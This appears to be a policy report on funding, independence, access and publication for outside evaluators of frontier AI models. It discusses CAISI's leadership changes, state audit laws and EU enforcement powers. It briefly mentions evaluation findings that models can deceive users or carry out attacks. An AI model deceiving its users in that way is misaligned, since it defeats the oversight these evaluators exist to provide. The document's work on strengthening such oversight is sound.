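Both revenue figures are unaudited run rates from press reports. A run rate projects recent sales over a full year, so it can change quickly. In late September, Axios reported that OpenAI's run rate was near $70bn. With that figure, the levy would fall to about 0.06%, and OpenAI would pay slightly more than Anthropic. A real levy would have to use audited revenue and define which sales count, especially for a company like Google that earns most of its money outside AI.

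Legislators also have to decide whether to fix the levy's total or its rate. If OpenAI no longer owed the levy, a total fixed at $80m would raise Anthropic's rate to about 0.12%, while a rate fixed at 0.08% would cut the evaluators' income to $52m. A fixed total gives evaluators more security. Including Google, Meta and xAI would make that total easier to bear because each company would pay a smaller share.

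An $80m levy would be comparable to what some legislators want to spend from taxes. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a draft that would authorise $100m a year for CAISI for three years. Raising $100m a year from the two developers would take just under 0.1% of their revenue.

The levy's cost is therefore a weak objection to it. A stronger objection is that the levy may raise little or nothing from foreign developers, such as Moonshot AI, or from developers that give their models away. Other developers or taxpayers would then have to pay to test those models.

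### Who pays under the new laws and pledges

Laws and public commitments are creating demand for outside evaluators, but they mostly leave developers to pay them directly.

Illinois has the strongest requirement. Starting in 2028, SB 315 requires yearly audits of large frontier developers by an auditor that is "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies. Because the developer hires the auditor, "financially independent" presumably rules out ownership and other business ties but not the audit fee. No official body assigns the auditors, so developers can look for a lenient one.

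California's SB 813 creates official credentials for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that check whether AI systems meet set standards. They can apply to the state by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. A second law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register if their audits concern compliance with state law. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says that neither law requires a developer to obtain an audit, although one can reduce its legal liability. Whoever wants an audit must order and pay for it.

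California may go further and require evaluators inside the companies that develop the most powerful AI systems. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom asked an expert group to advise by November on whether to do so.

Six technology companies signed the White House accord in September 2026. Each company is supposed to check its own controls, have an internal team review them, bring in an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the reports. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord isn't legally binding, names no auditors and sets no detailed standards for what they must test. Each company chooses its own auditor and would presumably pay for the work. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) calls the arrangement a giant loophole. Desai's company sells accredited AI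 assurance and could gain from stricter rules, but the accord wouldn't stop a developer from choosing a weak auditor.

Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September to embed independent evaluators in their companies. Anthropic soon announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture, and OpenAI later said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report, says that how to fund such evaluators is still an open question. The contracts suggest that developers will pay the evaluators, at least at first. If a developer withdrew its pledge, the evaluator could lose both its access and its income.

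| Measure | Must developers have an evaluation? | Who pays? | Who picks the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer | The developer, within the law's limits |
| California SB 813 | No | Whoever orders the audit | Whoever orders the audit |
| White House accord | No, it is a voluntary commitment | Presumably the developer | The developer |
| Embedded-evaluator pledges | No, they are voluntary | Apparently the developer | The developer |

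Bills in Congress would create more demand for assessments. The FRONTIER AI Act, for example, would require one every six months by an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. Tam's *United States* notes that no federal proposal for mandatory audits has become law.

More audits won't necessarily lead to better agentic tests. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its own safety procedures without building any task environments. Auditors who compete on price have little reason to pay for a new test suite that their rivals could also use. If legislators want audits to include demanding agentic tests, they will have to require them and fund the shared tasks.

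Illinois could make such a change more easily than most. Its law already requires large developers to pay for audits, so they can't free-ride as they could if the fee were optional. Before the first audits in 2028, the state could require developers to pay into a common fund and have an independent body assign the auditors. A small surcharge on each audit could then pay for shared tests.

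## Securing independence, access and publication

An evaluator that doesn't depend on developers for money can still depend on the government that funds it. Taxpayers fund CAISI, so no developer can cut its budget. Yet in 2026 it lost two directors within three months, and the Trump administration halted at least some of its public reports.

### What happened at CAISI

Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) relays a *Washington Post* account of the first departure. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, started as director on Monday 20 April, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. The newspaper's unnamed sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) gives a milder account,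 in which the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall while Burns was still onboarding. A Commerce official confirmed the change of plan, but the claims about the White House's role and motive come from anonymous sources.

Fall resigned in July. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, first reported the resignation on 20 July, citing two unnamed sources. A Commerce spokesperson confirmed that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also be acting head of CAISI. The administration gave no reason for Fall's departure, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. CAISI still had no permanent director on 8 November, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

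CAISI also became less open. In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. On 9 June The Standing, a small news site, published the first detailed account of the halt to publication, *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). It named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who told CAISI to stop until the administration had carried out its executive order of 2 June. Other evidence supports this account. On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and another White House official to let publication resume, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

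It's less clear how complete the halt was. In a letter of 13 August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained more narrowly that CAISI had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The result of its joint test of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July, also became public. The Associated Press may therefore have been slightly too broad when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

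The reports about White House supervision rely on unnamed officials. The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a Reuters summary carried by the Singapore broadcaster CNA on 12 October. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. A Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to co-manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about it.

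By 12 October news reports were also using the centre's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). The more important name change came in 2025, when the administration dropped "safety" from the title and shifted the centre's focus towards innovation, as SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports.

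Some decisions since November concern company-run oversight. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, led by the Director of National Intelligence, has met AI companies to discuss how to carry out the September accord. The companies promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report by iDNES.cz dated 4 December. They also want the accord's oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027 and judge their compliance. The incoming Democratic majorities in Congress have signalled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to Lau and colleagues.

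### Less independence or more influence

Critics in the Associated Press report worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that working closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

Some evidence supports the second view. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating reports of cybersecurity weaknesses. NDTV reported that the Commerce Department took part but CAISI did not. A White House official told The Information that the centre's leaders were moved because of poor coordination with Commerce. An evaluator's independence achieves little if decision-makers never consult it.

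The argument about money is weaker. The administration had asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget months before the October plan, so the move can't explain that request. Cairncross, who reportedly helped order the halt in publication, is one of the two officials the centre's leaders would report to. CAISI could well gain influence inside government while the public learns less from it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy. He said this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

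### Six protections and their costs

No single rule would have prevented everything that went wrong at CAISI. The table shows six protections, each aimed at a different failure.

| Protection | Failure it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term for the director | Dismissal for political reasons | A weak director is harder to remove |
| Multi-year money | Budget cuts as punishment for a report | Legislators respond more slowly to poor work |
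| Duty to publish | A quiet halt to reports | Staff time for security reviews, and some risk of helping attackers |
| Outside scientific board | Weak methods or political editing that outsiders don't notice | Fees, security clearances and slower reports |
| Rules on conflicts of interest and job changes | Favours to a past or future employer | A smaller pool of recruits |
| Control over what to test | Pressure to avoid awkward subjects | Tests may miss what ministers need to know |

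A fixed term is useful only if the law also limits the grounds for dismissal. A five-year term that the president could end at will would not have helped Burns. American courts may not uphold strict limits, given the recent Supreme Court decisions that worry the clearinghouse's proponents. A more modest law could require written reasons for a dismissal and set a deadline for appointing a successor.

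The wording of the exception is crucial in a publication rule. Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", which would leave the decision with the officials who had stopped it from publishing. A stronger rule would release every report after a set period, except for passages that an official certified in writing would help an attacker. A committee of legislators would receive a list of everything withheld.

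*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes several levels of disclosure. The company and an oversight body would see the full report. Standard-setters would get anonymized findings from many evaluations, and the public would get a statement of each test's scope, result and limitations. CAISI could use a similar system to disclose that a model had carried out an attack while withholding the details. But a short statement gives other scientists little to check, so a public funder should also require the evaluator to publish its methods.

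An outside board helps most if it can speak publicly or start an inquiry. The EU's AI Act provides for a panel of independent scientists who can formally alert the Commission to a serious risk from a model, and the Commission can then evaluate the model. A board that could only advise the director privately could have done little about CAISI's missing reports.

General civil-service rules already cover some conflicts of interest. US law generally bars federal employees from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, and British rules can delay a senior official's move to a company by up to two years. An evaluation body could also bar staff from testing a former employer's models for a year or two. Under such a rule, Burns could have led CAISI while someone else handled Anthropic, although this would have kept the director out of some of CAISI's most important work. If the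 body paid departing staff during a six-month waiting period, each specialist earning $300,000 would cost it $150,000. Five such departures a year would cost $750,000, or 7.5% of CAISI's budget.

Governments have a legitimate say in what a public evaluator tests. When the British government renamed its institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. *Key Institutional Considerations* likewise argues that evaluators shouldn't decide which risks justify regulation. As a reasonable compromise, ministers could publish broad priorities each year, and the evaluators could choose the models, tasks and methods. The evaluators could also reserve part of their budget for subjects ministers overlook. A fifth of CAISI's budget would be $2m, less than the yearly cost of one suite in the worked budget.

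### Voluntary access and legal power

The voluntary agreements that UK AISI and CAISI rely on can give evaluators early access and encourage a developer's engineers to share information they might withhold from a regulator. But the developer can end the arrangement, and if the reports about the White House and UK AISI are right, another government can in effect end it too.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model to check compliance when the company's documents are insufficient, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It can demand access to the model through the developer's interface or to the source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever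 is higher. The Commission can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

These powers mainly cover models that companies offer in the EU, so voluntary agreements may still provide earlier access. The Commission also needs staff who can design and run demanding tests. In the international joint exercises that Adan and colleagues studied, the EU AI Office ran tests that others had designed.

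The US government can also put strong pressure on developers, but this doesn't give CAISI a routine right to test. In June the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take its most advanced models offline, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The restrictions lasted nearly three weeks. In an August letter published by Senator Warner's office (2026), senators criticised "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American models and asked for a clear public framework. A developer that fears sudden export controls may cooperate with CAISI, but it can't know in advance what it must hand over or how the government will use the results.

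Gottheimer's bill, introduced on 10 November, would create a regular procedure for compulsory reviews. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a model and information about its training and safety tests. They would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deployment. The bill would establish who can demand access, but the agency is used to working in secret, so the law would need a separate duty to publish.

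Evaluators of AI agents also need access to more than the final answer. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. The booking may be correct even if the agent made a serious mistake along the way, which an evaluator can discover only from a record of every step. Developers may regard some of those records as trade secrets, so an agreement should name them.

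### When a developer refuses, delays or objects

Evaluators complain of refusals, short deadlines and limits on what they can publish. *Key Institutional Considerations* adds that disputes over publication already threaten the independence of the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed. It proposes a procedure for disagreements over access:

1. Before testing, the evaluator records its question, the model version, its methods and the evidence it needs.
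2. An oversight body checks that the request is proportionate and that the evaluator can keep the material secure.
3. A company that objects must offer an alternative.
4. If they can't agree, an arbitration authority makes a binding decision.
5. If evidence is still missing, the evaluator states what it could not assess.

The third step resembles the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets online platforms offer researchers other data or another means of access. The fifth is especially useful because "insufficient evidence" would count as a proper result, so a developer couldn't get a clean report by withholding information. That result still needs consequences; for example, an agency could refuse to buy any system that had received it.

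Arbitration requires a law or a binding contract. At the current pace of releases, a 30-day dispute could take up half the time before the next model is released, so an arbitrator would need to decide within days or have the power to postpone a release.

Without such a law, an evaluator that is refused access can buy ordinary access once the model is public and disclose that it had no access before release. If the developer delays, the evaluator can report how many days it had and which tests it skipped. The evaluator should settle its right to publish before testing starts. The developer could get 30 days, for instance, to point out security risks, trade secrets and factual errors, but should have no veto over the conclusions. An evaluator that accepts a veto in exchange for access may learn a lot, but if the developer blocks its findings, the model can look safer than it is.

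Evaluators with formal authority may also be unable to get important evidence if it belongs to somebody else. *Key Institutional Considerations* describes how Michigan's state auditor asked the state's unemployment agency for data on an algorithmic system. The agency relied on an outside developer for the data and did not provide complete and timely records, which impeded later audits. When a public body buys an AI agent, the purchase contract should therefore require the vendor to give evaluators the records they need.

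### Ties between evaluators and advocates

Leicht criticizes shared donors for the political damage such ties cause, but he doesn't show that a donor changed a test result. The Burns case partly supports his essay, which dates from around late 2024. According to the anonymous accounts, a career link was enough for an evaluator to lose his job, though the link was to a company in conflict with the government, not to an advocacy donor.

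Leicht also argues that evaluators have reasons to emphasise alarming results. A headline saying that a model can deceive its users is almost as effective if the model does so in 1% of runs as in 50%. Developers may also welcome such findings, because a dangerous model looks capable. People who already worry about AI see these results as proof of danger, while sceptics point out that the evaluators prompted the behaviour.

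Leicht's most serious warning is that if developers release models despite worrying results and no disaster follows, sceptics can use each release as a reason to ignore the next warning. He wants evaluations to lead to clear recommendations, from stopping a release to allowing it without limits, and to distinguish findings about the current model from those that only indicate a trend.

This would make results easier to use and reveal false alarms. But a government evaluator that recommended against a release would put its ministers in a difficult position, and they might respond by restricting its work. Leicht allows for someone other than the evaluator to make the recommendation. That seems wise for a body as exposed as CAISI, provided both the result and the recommendation are public.

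Replacing donors with taxpayers doesn't remove all these ties, because public bodies recruit from the same small field. *Key Institutional Considerations* cites a warning that evaluators share friends, professional networks and ideas about risk with developers' employees, and that this could produce a "monoculture". A public body can reduce this problem by hiring some security testers, statisticians and specialists from other industries. It can also ask a known critic to review an important test before publication.

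### From companies to ministers

Adan and colleagues define independence as freedom from undue influence by both the developers and the organisations that supply an evaluator's resources. CAISI has problems on both counts. Public money removes developers' financial hold over it, but they still control access, and ministers now control its budget, its leadership and, apparently, publication.

Political control can also do wider damage than a commercial contract, because a developer can usually suppress only reports about its own model, while a government can halt reports about every company. Ministers may want domestic products to look good and foreign ones to look bad.

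But outsiders have more ways to challenge a minister than to challenge a private client. Members of both parties questioned the halt publicly, and the incoming Congress can demand documents. Neither would have been easy with a confidential report that a company had bought. This accountability is slow, however. More than four months after Budd's letter, the Associated Press still described publication as stopped.

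Several evaluators under different governments offer better protection against a political halt than one. Suppose the American and British bodies each had a 20% chance of being halted in a given year. If the risks were independent, the chance of both stopping in the same year would be 4%. The real chance would be higher, because both bodies rely on the same American developers for access and the White House can influence those developers. A non-profit with its own donors would add some protection, particularly if it could test the public version of a model without special permission.

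### A checklist for outsiders

Anyone can check for most of these protections in a body's founding law, budget, mandate and published reports. The answers below describe UK AISI and CAISI at the end of 2026.

| Question | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Does a law limit the director's dismissal? | No, it has no law of its own | No, and two directors left within three months |
| Is money secure beyond this year? | Partly, through multi-year spending plans | No, and the yearly sum is only a ceiling |
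| Must it publish, and does it? | No law of its own requires it, but it publishes regularly | No law of its own requires it, and officials halted reports in June |
| Does a law let an outside scientific board criticise it publicly? | No law creates such a board for it | No law creates such a board for it |
| Do rules cover shares, past employers and future jobs? | General civil-service rules | General federal rules |
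| Who decides what it tests? | The institute, within limits set by ministers | The centre, within limits set by Congress and the administration |
| Can it demand an unreleased model? | No | No |

UK AISI and CAISI have similar legal protection and differ mainly in how their governments have behaved. UK AISI publishes more because ministers have let it, and a future minister could stop its reports without changing any law. If Congress passes the bill to give CAISI a legal basis, outsiders should check whether the final text also protects the director and the publication of individual evaluations, since a permanent centre could still lack a director and leave results unpublished.
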